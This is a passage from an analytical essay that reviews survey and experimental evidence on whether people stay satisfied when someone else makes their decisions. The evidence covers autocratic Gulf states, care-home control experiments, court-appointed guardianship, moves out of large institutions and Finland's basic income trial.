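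Fear of criticizing the government is a weaker explanation for the ladder scores. Rating your life a 5 doesn't criticize the government, and Cambodians rated their lives low in the same survey in which nearly all of them said they were satisfied with their freedom. Saudi Arabia's ladder score of 6.817 is therefore easier to trust than the Emirates' 90% satisfaction with freedom.

### Governments that people accept

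Some of the support people express is genuine. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) also used list experiments, and found that a majority of Chinese people trust the central government even after allowing for those who exaggerate their trust.

A government can earn acceptance by following fair procedures, such as honest elections, or by delivering results, such as order, growth and good hospitals. A guardian would have to rely almost entirely on results. Waterschoot and Ryan think that people in countries with young or fragile democratic institutions may judge their government mainly by results, and so may consider it legitimate even if it falls well short of democratic standards. Their theory predicts that people who accept such a government can still feel autonomous. They used three sets of surveys to test whether feeling autonomous depends on how democratic a country is or on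 how democratic its people think it is.

In the first study, 54,673 people in 28 European countries rated how democratic their country was from 0 to 10. In every country, those who gave higher ratings felt more autonomous and were more satisfied with their lives. On average, people one standard deviation higher on perceived democracy were .23 standard deviations more satisfied. This difference fell to about zero when the researchers controlled for how autonomous people felt. They conclude that seeing their country as democratic makes people more satisfied mainly by making them feel autonomous.

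The second study compared 33 European countries, using 36,831 interviews and the Democracy Index, a score from 0 to 10 that the Economist Intelligence Unit gives each country. Countries one standard deviation higher on the index were .72 standard deviations higher on average autonomy. When the model included perceived democracy, this difference fell to .23. The corresponding difference in life satisfaction fell from .81 to .36. The study measured perceived democracy by how satisfied people were with the way democracy worked in their country, not by how democratic they thought the country was.

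The third study used data from the World Values Survey and its European sister survey, covering 111,909 people in 92 countries. Worldwide, the correlation between the Democracy Index and average autonomy was only .33 (about 11% of variation shared), compared with .71 (about 50%) among the European countries. The two studies measured autonomy with different questions, but part of the difference probably comes from the wider range of governments in the worldwide sample. Nearly all prosperous European countries are democracies, while several prosperous countries in Asia and the Gulf are not.

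Waterschoot and Ryan also looked at how 57 of these countries changed between 2005 and 2022. When a country's Democracy Index score rose, people tended to see it as slightly more democratic (a correlation of .14), but the index had almost no correlation with autonomy (.02), life satisfaction (.02) or happiness (.00). These low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that political freedom matters little to how people feel, because democracy scores changed little in most countries over that period. The autonomy answers also varied widely, which suggests that the correlations reflect differences between individuals. If so, even a real effect of politics would look small, because a change of government affects a whole country at once, while most differences in feeling are between people in the same country.

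### Why the models don't prove a cause

The fall from .72 to .23 comes from a mediation model, which divides the link between two variables into a part that passes through a third and a part that does not. Waterschoot and Ryan interpret the result as a causal chain in which democratic institutions make people feel they live in a democracy, and this feeling makes them autonomous. The model would divide the link in much the same way even if there were no such chain.

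Suppose that prosperity makes countries more democratic, makes people more satisfied with their democracy and makes them feel autonomous, while democracy itself has no effect on autonomy. If prosperity correlates at .8 with each of the other three, those three correlate with one another at .64 (.8 × .8). A researcher who predicted autonomy from the Democracy Index alone would get a coefficient of .64, and adding satisfaction with democracy as a second predictor would reduce it to .39. The researcher might conclude that satisfaction with democracy explains about two-fifths of democracy's effect on autonomy, even though democracy has no such effect in this example.

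The researchers controlled for household income, but only as a position within each country's own income distribution. A Dane and a Bulgarian in the middle of their national distributions count as equally rich, so the control does little to remove differences in national wealth. Waterschoot and Ryan acknowledge that cause may also run the other way, because parents and schools that demand obedience may produce citizens who sustain an authoritarian government.

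The size of the fall is also doubtful. Among the 33 countries, the index correlated at .71 with autonomy and .53 with satisfaction with democracy, which itself correlated at .53 with autonomy. An ordinary regression on those figures would give the index a coefficient of (.71 − .53 × .53) ÷ (1 − .53²), or about .60. The published model, which gives .23, is more elaborate, and that may account for some of the difference, but .23 is hard to reconcile with the correlations. By the simpler calculation, most of the link between democracy and autonomy in Europe doesn't depend on how satisfied people are with democracy.

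### Economic freedom

People without a vote may still be free to trade, change jobs or open a shop, and these liberties could explain why they feel in control. Pitlik and Rode (2014) tested this in *Free to Choose?*, using answers from 262,362 people in 76 countries to the World Values Survey question on freedom and control. Their measure of economic freedom runs from 0 to 10 and covers the size of government, property rights, sound money, foreign trade and regulation.

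Each extra point of economic freedom was associated with an increase of 0.19 on the ten-point freedom and control scale, about as much as moving up two tenths of the national income distribution. Democracy had no significant effect in the main model. In an alternative model, its effect was significant but weak, at 0.02 points for each step on a ten-point democracy scale. The model compares each country largely with itself over time, so lasting cultural differences between countries such as Singapore and Sweden can't explain the result.

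Economic freedom mattered most to the poor. Each extra point of economic freedom was associated with an increase of almost 0.3 for people in the lowest tenth of incomes, but the effect was not significant for those in the top three tenths. Pitlik and Rode suggest that money already gives rich people choices, so they gain less from open markets. A guardian that made everybody rich might therefore make economic freedom less important, although the rich people in these data may also enjoy being richer than their neighbours.

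The index comes from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that campaigns for free markets. The index is easy to check because it uses published data from other sources, but its definition of freedom reflects the institute's views. High public spending lowers a country's score, so a guardian that provided free housing and health care would count as restricting freedom for that reason alone.

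Pitlik and Rode argue that reverse causation is a small problem, because one person's sense of control can't change national policy. But a whole population that comes to feel more in control may well vote for freer markets. An economic recovery could also both encourage a government to open markets and make people feel more in control.

*Economic freedom and life satisfaction* (2023) uses 238,944 observations from 78 countries between 1990 and 2020, and attributes 18% of the link between economic freedom and life satisfaction to individual autonomy. This estimate comes from another mediation model with the weaknesses just described. Sound money and freedom to trade internationally were the parts of economic freedom most closely tied to autonomy. People probably find it easier to plan their lives when prices are stable and shops are well stocked, and a guardian could provide both without giving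 anyone a vote.

The Emirates offer some of these conditions. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of Economic Freedom* (2026) rates the country's property rights above the world average and its courts below it, and notes that individuals pay no income tax. Heritage is an American conservative think tank that promotes low taxes and free markets. Freedom House is less favourable, giving the Emirates one point out of four for the right to own property and run a business. Heritage may be thinking mainly of investors, while Freedom House considers all residents.

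### How far these states resemble guardianship

People in the Emirates can't vote out their rulers, just as they couldn't vote out a guardian. Most residents still decide for themselves what to buy, whom to see and how to spend an evening, and many choose their work and their spouse, though the low scores for personal autonomy show that not everyone can. These countries therefore provide evidence about what happens when people have no political say, but little about what happens when people can't make everyday choices.

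The United Arab Emirates is also a poor test of how people react to losing political say, because few people there ever had it. Emiratis went from British protection to rule by their own hereditary families, and migrants from Kerala never expected to vote in Dubai. Losing the vote could hurt Danes much more than never having had it hurts Emiratis.

Asking people how satisfied they are with their freedom may also miss some of the harm. In Waterschoot and Ryan's American survey, seeing the country as autocratic, for example as having a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections, was unrelated to autonomy but directly related to symptoms of depression and anxiety. They suspect that people who see their country this way feel coerced, which is worse than merely lacking a sense of choice. Neither their surveys nor Gallup's question measured feeling coerced. An Emirati could be satisfied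 with what she can do with her life and still be afraid to criticize the people in charge.

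## What happens when care-home residents are given more control

People in care homes live under something closer to guardianship than most residents of the Emirates do. The home provides meals, shelter and nursing, and its staff decide much of what residents do during the day. *The palliative care experience in Irish nursing homes during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 118 residents, relatives and staff. Of these, 89% agreed that the home was comfortable and well kept, but only 42% agreed that residents got up and went to bed when they wanted.

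Control is also easier to study in a care home than in a country. Researchers cannot randomly assign elections to countries, but psychologists have given some care-home residents more say over their days than others and compared how they fared.

### Two floors in Connecticut

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin described the most famous of these experiments in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). Nearly every introductory psychology course in the United States teaches it, according to Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010). Langer and Rodin suspected that many nursing-home residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide, and that some of the damage was reversible.

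They chose two floors with similar residents in a home in Hamden, Connecticut, and randomly assigned a treatment to each. The home's administrator then called a meeting on each floor. The administrator told the 47 residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves and should be deciding how to arrange their furniture, how to spend their time and what they wanted changed. On the second floor, the administrator told the 44 residents that the staff were responsible for making the home a place where residents could be happy.

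Residents on both floors were offered a plant and a film, but on the second floor the staff made the decisions about them. Fourth-floor residents decided whether they wanted a plant, picked one and looked after it themselves. They also chose whether to see the film and on which of two evenings. On the second floor, a nurse handed out the plants, the staff watered them, and residents learned later which evening the staff had chosen for them.

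A week before the meetings and again three weeks after them, researchers asked residents how happy they were in general. In the World Database of Happiness, which appears to have converted the answers to a ten-point scale, happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The difference between the two changes, about half a point, was statistically significant.

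The staff saw a much bigger change than the residents reported. On an overall score, 93% of the fourth-floor residents improved, compared with 21% on the second floor. The nurses reported that fourth-floor residents spent more time visiting other residents and talking to staff. More of them went to the film, and ten entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, compared with one from the second floor.

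Nearly a third of the half-point difference in happiness came from a drop on the second floor, where hearing that the staff would take care of everything may have lowered residents' spirits. The experiment compared residents given more control than usual with residents pointedly reminded that they had little, so it doesn't show how much extra control adds to ordinary care-home life.

The administrator's speech is also a problem because it changed along with the choices and may have caused most of the effect. A plant and a film evening are very small things to decide, and fourth-floor residents could probably have moved their furniture before anyone told them they could. The administrator also told them that making the home a happy place was up to them, which could have made some reluctant to admit that they were unhappy. Residents' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly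 between the floors afterwards, although more than a fifth of them said they didn't understand the question.

Only 45 of the 91 residents supplied usable happiness ratings. If the frailest or gloomiest residents didn't answer, the result may not apply to them. The nurses, who weren't told the purpose of the study, could rate residents who were unable to rate themselves. But the nurses on the second floor presumably noticed whether residents or staff were watering the plants.

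The experiment also randomly assigned two floors rather than 91 individual residents. Anything else that happened on one floor during those weeks, such as a stomach bug or the arrival of a popular nurse, would look like an effect of the treatment. If just 5% of the variation in happiness came from which floor people lived on, the 45 answers would give about as much information as 22 answers from residents assigned individually. The 5% is a guess, and it can't be checked with only two floors.

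Mike Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, adds that fitter people may live on higher floors because they can manage the stairs. This possibility matters a great deal for the deaths Langer and Rodin reported later, but less for the happiness result, because they compared each floor with its own earlier ratings.

### Eighteen months later

Rodin and Langer went back to the home after 18 months and published the results in 1977. Nurses still rated the residents who had been encouraged to take responsibility more highly, and those residents' health seemed to have held up better. Seven of the 47 had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor (30%).

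This finding made the study famous, but the statistics were wrong. The original paper gave a z-score of 3.14 for the difference in deaths. A z-score measures how far a result lies from the result expected if the treatment did nothing, and by convention a result is significant above 1.96. A correction published a year later lowered the score to about 1.7 and included a call for a more cautious interpretation. If the treatment had no effect on survival, a difference this large would turn up about eight times in a hundred.

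Christopher Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, recalculated the result with a more common test and also found it was not significant. The same figures give a plausible range from 2 percentage points more deaths among residents given responsibility to 32 points fewer. Because the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one, Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect on mortality. Even if each resident had been randomly assigned individually, there would be too little data to decide between the two.

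The correction was rarely cited. The clinical psychologist James Coyne found 848 citations of the study and six of the correction, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?* in the trade publication McKnight's. In August 2026, *The distinctiveness of human aging II* still cited Langer and Rodin's work as demonstrating that more discretion and responsibility benefit residents' health.

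### Visits from students

In another early experiment, reported in *Effects of control and predictability on the physical and psychological well-being of the institutionalized aged*, Richard Schulz (1976) individually assigned 40 retirement-home residents to four groups of ten. University students visited three of the groups for about two months. Residents in the first group decided when their student came and how long the visit lasted. Those in the second had no say but knew the times in advance, and those in the third never knew when the student would come. The fourth group had no student visitors. Schulz matched the number and length of visits across the three visited groups.

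The residents who controlled the visits ended up healthier, more active and more hopeful than those who received surprise visits or none. But the residents who only knew the times did just as well. This counts against the view that people need to make decisions themselves, and a guardian could easily announce a timetable and keep to it. With ten people in each group, though, Schulz could have reliably detected only a very large difference, so he may have missed some extra benefit of control. Knowing the time of a visit also gives a person some control, since she can plan her day around it.

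The students stopped visiting when the study ended. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978), in *Long-term effects of control and predictability-enhancing interventions*, checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months later. Residents who had benefited from controlling or predicting the visits had declined steeply, while those who had received surprise visits or none had stayed much the same.

The residents who got surprise visits also lost their students, so losing company can't be the whole explanation. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents had come to see themselves as able to run their own lives, and kept that belief after the researchers left. The residents in Schulz's study had control only over a visitor, and lost it when the visits ended. This explanation draws on the theory of learned helplessness, in which people stop trying after finding that nothing they do makes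 a difference.

The decline may also have more ordinary explanations. Residents who could look forward to a visit may have grown fonder of their students and missed them more. The groups were also so small that two or three serious illnesses could produce a steep average decline.

Still, the result suggests a risk in giving people control that somebody else can take back. A guardian with the final say could grant people many choices, but it could also withdraw them later, and people might then end up worse off than if they had never had them. Its defenders can reply that a reliable guardian would have no reason to withdraw a choice that was doing people good.

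### Later trials

A later experiment closely followed the Connecticut design. In *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, 14 residents heard a message about control and responsibility and got real opportunities to exercise both, while 14 others heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The first group reported having more choice and control, which the Connecticut residents had not clearly done. They also scored higher on self-esteem and on how competent they felt, after allowing for their earlier scores. But the groups again differed in both the message they heard and the choices they had, so the gains can't be attributed to the choices alone, and higher self-esteem doesn't necessarily mean higher life satisfaction.

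In a Danish trial, researchers built a programme around the daily activities that each nursing-home resident said mattered most to them. Andresen and Puggaard (2008) describe the plan for the trial, which covered 55 people in nine homes, in *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*. According to a review by Moilanen, Kangasniemi and colleagues (2020), *Older people’s perceived autonomy in residential care*, the result showed that individual support can enable autonomy. The trial mainly measured how autonomous people felt, so it supports the claim that homes can make residents feel more autonomous, but not that this makes them more satisfied with their lives.

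Recent studies have done little to fill the gap. Smith, Snow and Hilgeman (2025), in *Implementation and Sustainability of Autonomy Initiatives in Long-Term Care Settings*, used data from a randomized study in eight American nursing homes for veterans, where staff learned to offer more individual choice. The homes rated their own practices on a scale from 0 to 2, which is weaker evidence than reports from the veterans themselves. Wheeler, Abbey and Capra (2025), in *Choice on the menu in residential aged care*, interviewed residents before and after a home introduced restaurant-style dining with more choice of meals. They call choice of food an underrated way to maintain autonomy, but they studied only one home and had no comparison group. *Autonomy, quality of care, life satisfaction, and depressive symptoms*, from October 2026, compares residents in Poland and Slovakia without changing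 anyone's level of control.

Fifty years after the Connecticut experiment, the evidence that more control makes residents happier still consists of a few small trials, most of which measured something other than happiness.

### The correlations

Much more evidence comes from studies that only measured how autonomous residents felt. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) covers 30 reports on 2,668 people. Residents who felt more autonomous tended to be better off, with an average correlation of .33 (plausible range .27 to .39). Those who felt more controlled tended to be worse off, with an average correlation of −.16 (−.27 to −.06).

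Neither figure comes from an experiment. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomized trials, too few and too different to combine. One reduced residents' anxiety, and the other, which used a giant board game to encourage exercise, increased their physical activity. The rest of the data can't show whether autonomy makes residents feel well or whether cheerful and healthy residents feel more autonomous. Staff may also let a healthy person do things they would forbid a frail one to do.

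The averages combine several outcomes, which look different when separated:

| Outcome | Correlation with autonomy | Correlation with being controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological wellbeing | .33 | −.28 |
| Physical wellbeing | .28 | .02 |
| Willingness to rely on staff | .39 | −.16 |

For psychological wellbeing, the outcome most like life satisfaction, feeling controlled mattered almost as much as feeling autonomous. The overall link (−.16) is weaker partly because feeling controlled had no link with physical health, and partly because the researchers counted some inner pressures as control, such as exercising out of guilt, which had no clear link with wellbeing. Only eight studies measured control, and they showed signs of publication bias.

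The figure for autonomy is also broad, because about half of the results behind it came from scales that cover all three needs in self-determination theory, not just autonomy. A resident with a good friend in the home would score higher on such a scale even if the staff decided everything. The studies of autonomy support, meaning whether residents felt that others listened to them and respected their wishes, come closer to measuring how a home treats people. Their average correlation with wellbeing was .26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in wellbeing.

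Most of the data came from Western countries, particularly France. The one Chinese study found a correlation of .37, similar to the others, but one study is weak evidence about a whole culture.

### Small choices within full provision

The residents whose interviews Bradshaw and colleagues reviewed mostly wanted modest things, such as making their own beds, choosing their food, arranging their wardrobes and having staff knock before coming in. They complained about having to go to bed at six in the evening, or about staff who refused to take them to the toilet because they had been a couple of hours earlier. A guardian could grant all of these wishes without giving up anything important, and it could not cite a staff shortage as a reason to refuse.

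Many residents were also glad to hand over some decisions. Some had willingly given up cooking, and one said of being dependent, "that is a feeling of safety". A review by Moilanen and colleagues describes a survey of 560 Germans in which residents chose when to take an active part in decisions and when to leave them to others. In a Dutch study from the same review, residents valued closeness to other people more than autonomy. In Norway, half of the residents and relatives interviewed accepted coercion because they believed the staff were acting in the patient's best interest.

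Living in an institution doesn't necessarily make people feel less free, either. Two studies by Boyle in the same review found that residents of institutions felt they had more choice than older people cared for in their own homes. A daughter or a visiting carer with a tight schedule can be more restrictive than a well-run care home. *Health-related quality of life among nursing home residents* found that quality of life in a group of Austrian nursing homes was quite high overall, even though autonomy was clearly its weakest part.

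Defenders of guardianship can therefore argue that people live contentedly under a provider that makes the large decisions, as long as they still make the small ones themselves. Opponents can reply that even small decisions seem to matter a lot to people. If residents of a clean, comfortable home resent a fixed bedtime, people might resent a guardian's larger decisions far more. No care-home experiment has tested this, because none gave residents the final say over the budget, the staff or the rules.

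Care homes also show how hard it is for a provider to respect the choices it grants. For *Nudging in the nursing home*, researchers interviewed carers who insisted that residents had the right to refuse care. But when asked about their successes, the carers typically described getting residents to accept care they had refused. One woman always said no to a shower, so a carer turned on the water without asking and began with her feet, and the woman said it was lovely. A survey that evening would probably have found her satisfied, but it would not have recorded that the carer had overridden her decision. A guardian that understood people very well could override their decisions in the same way on a much larger scale, and might regard this as kindness.

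The residents are an unusual group as well. Most moved in because they could no longer manage alone, and Bradshaw and colleagues note that residents often accept their declining abilities and expect their choices to be minor. A healthy 30-year-old would want to decide where to live, whom to marry and what work to do, and might find little comfort in choosing between two film nights. How residents came to live in the home also seems to matter. In a small Swedish study that Bradshaw and colleagues cite, every satisfied resident had taken part in the decision to move in, a choice that people born under a guardian would never have had.

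## How people fare under guardians, in institutions and under outside rule

Care-home residents usually keep the legal right to refuse what the staff propose, though staff sometimes ignore it. A court can take that right away. In the United States, a judge who finds that an adult can't make some or all decisions may appoint a guardian to make them. The adult keeps some decision rights under limited guardianship but almost none under full guardianship. The guardian may be a relative, a professional or a public agency, and may decide where the person lives, what medical treatment they get and whether they can marry.

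*Beyond Guardianship*, a literature review for the National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, cites an estimate of about 1.5 million adults under legal guardianship. The estimate is rough because many states can't report how many active cases they have.

### Adults with a court-appointed guardian

National Core Indicators' *What Do NCI Data Tell Us About People With IDD* (2021) compares adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities who do and don't have guardians. All of them receive public services that help with housing, care or work. In the 2018–19 survey, 53.4% had a guardian.

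| Decision the person makes | With a guardian | Without a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Where to live | 46.0% | 68.5% |
| Whom to live with | 33.8% | 55.5% |
| Daily schedule | 80.1% | 89.8% |
| What to buy with spending money | 86.7% | 94.1% |

The gaps are more than 20 percentage points for the large decisions but 10 or less for the small ones. Most guardians apparently leave people to plan their own day. Many people without a guardian don't choose their home either, presumably because families and service providers can decide a great deal without a court order.

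The comparison could mislead because judges are supposed to appoint guardians for people who have more trouble deciding. Suppose that 80% of people with mild disabilities choose where they live, compared with 30% of people with severe ones, with or without a guardian. If 68% of people with guardians and 23% of those without had severe disabilities, the survey results would still be 46.0% and 68.5%. The other four percentages are invented, but they show that differences in who gets a guardian could produce the whole gap.

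Researchers have tried to remove this problem by controlling for disability. The Institute on Community Integration's *Indicators of Self-Determination in Wisconsin using National Core Indicators Data* controlled for people's level of intellectual disability, mobility, mental health and behavioural needs, and whether they could speak. In the national sample, people with guardians still had less choice about daily life and about their homes, jobs and staff. Houseworth, Stancliffe and Tichá (2019), in *Examining the National Core Indicators' Potential to Monitor Rights of People*, used similar controls and found that people with guardians were less likely to have a job and had less social privacy.

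These controls are coarse. Two people whose disability counts as "moderate" may differ greatly in how well they handle money, which a judge would notice but a survey wouldn't record. But the share of people with a guardian ranged from 14.6% in one state to 86.4% in another. Disability can't vary that much between states, so local law and habit must decide many cases. School staff, for example, often advise parents to become guardians when a disabled child grows up, according to National Core Indicators. Many people under guardians in one state must therefore closely resemble people without guardians in another, so comparing life satisfaction between states with high and low rates of guardianship would avoid much of the selection problem.

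The lower employment may come partly from how services treat people with guardians. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* cites an analysis by Nord and colleagues, which found that people with guardians had a quarter lower odds of having a job as a goal in their service plan. People without that goal get no help finding work. Among those with the goal, the type of job did not differ significantly by whether they had a guardian.

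None of these figures measures how people feel about their lives, and we would expect people to make fewer choices when someone else has the legal authority to make them. National Core Indicators also writes that guardianship causes feelings of "helplessness, hopelessness, and inadequacy", citing the National Council on Disability. But the council's literature review takes part of that wording from a 1975 book on motivation by Edward Deci, a founder of self-determination theory, and applies the theory to guardianship without testing it.

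Direct evidence is scarce. According to the council's review, the data are too poor to show even whether people with guardians are safer than others. The review describes a survey by the legal scholar A. Frank Johns of 22 American projects, studies and conferences between 1961 and 1996, in which he cited no clear finding that guardianship improved people's lives. That is a poor record for an arrangement meant to protect people, but it doesn't show that guardianship harms them.

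When people fare badly under a guardian, the cause may be how the guardian treats them. In a study of 15 public guardianship programmes, 11 reported that between 60% and 97% of the people they served lived in institutions. Other investigations found guardians who stole from old people or neglected them. A benevolent guardian would do neither, so misery in such cases is weak evidence about the effect of losing decision rights itself.

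Some people clearly benefit from having a guardian. Guardians in New York arranged home care, meals and health insurance for the people in their charge. A 2015 review of court cases found that some people asked to have their rights restored even though they had improved because of medical treatment under a guardian. Most people under guardians never go to court, though, so these cases can't show how many want their rights back.

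*The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* also cites research by Werner and Chabany, who found that although some guardians took their power too far, people under guardians often went along with the guardian's decisions. That doesn't necessarily mean they agreed with the decisions.

### Improvement under a Spanish guardian

The most favourable evidence comes from *Evaluación de la calidad de vida en una muestra de personas* (Pallarés, Perdigón and colleagues, 2014), which assessed 86 people with severe mental illness in Madrid. The same charity was their guardian or, with narrower powers, their curator. They lived in private homes or unsupervised lodgings. The charity helped them get medical care, income and other services, and a court ruling set which decisions they could no longer make.

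Researchers compared 65 people who had been under the charity's authority for more than three years with 21 who had been under it for less than 18 months. The longer-standing group scored 97 on an index of quality of life, about average for the comparison population, while the newer group scored 80, near the bottom fifth. The difference is more than a standard deviation. The longer-standing group had better emotional wellbeing, relationships and physical health. Their self-determination was not significantly better, which the researchers expected because the court ruling still limited what people could decide.

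If the guardian caused this improvement, people's lives can improve greatly without their regaining decision rights. But the researchers compared different people, not the same people over time. Nearly two-thirds of those who had been under guardianship longer were men, compared with fewer than a quarter of the newer group. Courts also tend to step in when somebody's life is at its worst, and many people would recover somewhat from a crisis under any arrangement.

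The study also left out anyone in residential care. People who deteriorated during eight years under the guardian and moved into a facility would be missing from the longer-standing group, which would make that group look healthier even if the guardian had helped nobody.

The charity's own staff supplied the ratings, too, and the people themselves might have answered differently. The staff scored both groups higher for self-determination than for anything else, although everyone in them had lost legal powers. The table comparing the groups also seems to contain a copying error, because it repeats the longer-standing group's score for material wellbeing in the row for personal development. With the score from the paper's other table, personal development would be significantly higher in that group, contrary to what the researchers concluded.

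In *Applying a Bill of Rights for People Under Guardianship in Rural Areas*, Teaster and Shealy (2023) examined every new guardianship of an adult in one part of rural Virginia over three years. In contrast to the improvement in Madrid, no guardian reported any improvement in the person's mental or physical health. However, the most common conditions were dementia and intellectual disability, which are unlikely to improve much under anyone's care.

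People under guardians are also likely to be less satisfied than average for reasons that predate the guardianship. *Findings on Happiness and FREEDOM* (Veenhoven, 2009) lists a survey of 2,682 Finns by Kainulainen. Those who had ever become dependent on others rated their life satisfaction at 3.58 on a five-step scale, compared with 3.90 for those who never had. Illness and lost income probably explain part of that gap, and most people who get a guardian have been ill or lost income.

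### Help with deciding

Under supported decision-making, disabled people keep the right to make their own decisions. People they trust explain and discuss the options and help carry out the choice. If losing authority is itself harmful, people with this arrangement should fare better than similar people under full guardianship, even if both groups get plenty of help.

The research director Carli Friedman compared disabled Americans who had "assisted" decision-making with those under full guardianship, using interviews with about 6,000 disabled people between 2016 and 2023, as Kennedy (2024) reports in *Supported Decision-Making*. People with assisted decision-making were more likely to be safe from abuse, to have friends, to feel that others respected them and to choose their own goals. They were also 1.8 times as likely to be connected to networks of family, friends and other unpaid supporters.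 Friedman controlled for people's support needs and other characteristics.

People may have avoided full guardianship because they already had friends. Supported decision-making requires supporters, and a judge is more likely to appoint a guardian for a person who has none. The category also includes limited guardianship, so the results don't isolate supported decision-making. Friedman's organisation, the Council on Quality and Leadership, openly campaigns for fewer full guardianships. She concludes that fewer of them would improve quality of life, but a comparison of different people can't establish that.

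People with assisted decision-making were 1.5 times less likely than those who decided independently to choose where and with whom they lived, and 1.6 times less likely to choose their services. Helpers can steer a decision without having the legal right to make it. The Institute on Community Integration found that people with guardians were more likely than others to have public budgets that disabled people are supposed to direct themselves, and it suspects that guardians often control the money. Nationally, having such a budget was not associated with more choice about homes, jobs or staff, and it was associated with slightly less choice in everyday life.

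Before-and-after studies could avoid some of these problems, but the existing ones are tiny. The Arc of Northern Virginia's *SDM Pilot Project Final Report* (2021) describes a pilot whose ten participants reported becoming more independent and having a better quality of life. But the project also gave them a good deal of attention and teaching, and it had no comparison group. Hyseni, Martinis and colleagues (2026), in *'I Want to Be Interdependent'*, have begun to explore supported decision-making with people who have serious mental illness. The title fits self-determination theory's distinction between autonomy and independence.

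### Leaving large institutions

For much of the twentieth century, rich countries housed many people with intellectual disabilities in large institutions. Residents had beds, meals and nursing, but staff decided when they got up, what they ate and who slept in the next bed. From the 1960s onwards, governments began moving residents into group homes and flats, which let researchers compare the same people before and after the move.

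Most studies of moves from institutions to community homes find that people do better after the move. Kozma, Mansell and Beadle-Brown (2009) reviewed 68 studies of residential settings published over a decade, and most found better results in community homes for seven of the ten outcomes examined, including choice. *Self-Determination Research* concludes that people have more opportunity to make choices in ordinary neighbourhoods than in segregated settings. McCausland and colleagues cite a 2019 review by McCarron and others that linked leaving institutions to a better quality of life but found mixed results on some outcomes.

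Studies that follow the same people before and after they move from an institution to a small home avoid the selection problem in research on guardians, but the move changes almost everything at once. Someone who goes from a ward of thirty to a house for four gets a bedroom, quieter evenings, better food and staff who know their name, and may also get to choose their breakfast. If they become happier, we can't tell how much the choice contributed. This matters because a guardian could provide the other improvements while still making every decision.

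Many families opposed the moves, fearing that their relatives would be unsafe. Larson and Lakin (1991) reviewed American surveys of parents and found that large majorities were satisfied with the institution while their child lived there and with the community home after the move. Defenders of guardianship can point out that people who dread a guardian may be mistaken, as these parents were about the moves. But the parents' earlier satisfaction with the institution also shows how easily people approve of whatever arrangement already exists, which makes approval under a guardian less convincing. Residents may also have felt differently from their parents, and those who could not speak were often missing from surveys.

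For *Happiness in Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Matikka and Ojanen (2002) interviewed 376 Finnish adults aged 18 to 77. They asked a yes-or-no question about whether participants were happy with their lives, and nine more about control over everyday matters, such as whether they had a key to their home, could take a snack when they wanted, had chosen where to live and could invite friends.

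On a control scale from 0 to 100, happy people averaged 75.8 and the others 65.5, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Matikka and Ojanen also asked a carer, or someone else who knew the person well, six similar questions. On that scale the happy group averaged 81.3 and the others 75.6, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The weaker result, based on staff answers, may be more trustworthy. People with intellectual disabilities are more likely than others to say yes to an interviewer whatever the question. Since "yes" meant happy, and also meant more control on most of the nine questions, this tendency would create a link between control and happiness even if control had no effect. Staff answers don't have this problem, but staff may overrate how free residents are, and they answered different questions, with none about snacks, cooking or bank accounts. The true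 link is probably between the two estimates.

The same people's happiness also varied with where they lived, as Matikka and Ojanen report:

| Home | People | Happy with their lives |
|---|---|---|
| With parents or another family | 42 | 93% |
| With a friend | 12 | 92% |
| Alone | 58 | 91% |
| With a spouse | 14 | 86% |
| Group home, more than 5 people | 173 | 84% |
| Group home, 3–5 people | 40 | 80% |
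| Institution | 37 | 76% |

People in institutions were the least happy, but three-quarters of them still said they were happy. People living with their families were the happiest, although parents can be strict. American data from the Institute on Community Integration also show that people have less choice living with family than living independently. Company and affection may have made up for some of the lost control.

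The differences could partly be chance. The World Database of Happiness lists them as significant, with a chi-square of 7.8, but a comparison of seven groups needs at least 12.6 to be significant. The result is clearer when the groups are merged, with about 91% of people in private homes happy, compared with 82% in group homes and institutions. Those in private homes probably also had milder disabilities. The database also reports that 93% of the whole sample were happy, while the housing figures imply 85%, so at least one of these numbers is wrong or comes from a different set of answers.

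A smaller British study that Veenhoven lists makes it less likely that low mood explains the whole link. Holloway and Carson asked 70 psychiatric patients about similar matters, such as privacy, choosing their own clothes and whether mealtimes could change to fit their plans. Their answers correlated .35 with satisfaction, and .39 after the researchers controlled for depression.

### The same money with fewer conditions

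Finland came close to testing directly what happens when people keep their benefits but are supervised less. Unemployed Finns on basic benefits have to report to the authorities, look for work and accept suitable offers or training, and can lose money if they don't. In 2017 and 2018, the government exempted some of them from these conditions.

*Basic income experiment* (2020), from Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, reports that 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 received €560 a month, with no conditions and no means test. The University of Helsinki's *Universal basic income experiment in Finland* notes that this roughly equalled the basic unemployment benefit after tax, and that recipients were chosen at random. Everyone else on the basic benefit served as the control group. Because selection was random, recipients should not have been healthier, more cheerful or more capable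 than the control group at the start.

Recipients in Finland's basic income experiment rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group. They were also more confident that they could influence their lives, finances and job prospects, averaging 3.2 against 2.9 on a five-point scale, according to The Nomad Today, a news site. That difference remained after researchers controlled for age, education, health and other factors. In interviews described in Kela's *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, recipients spoke of greater autonomy and better opportunities to take part in society, whether or not their employment had changed.

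Half a point is a large gain for a policy that hardly changed people's income while they were out of work. If the whole gain came from fewer conditions, it would be about three times the effect that Kesavayuth and colleagues estimated for a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived control among the Australians they followed.

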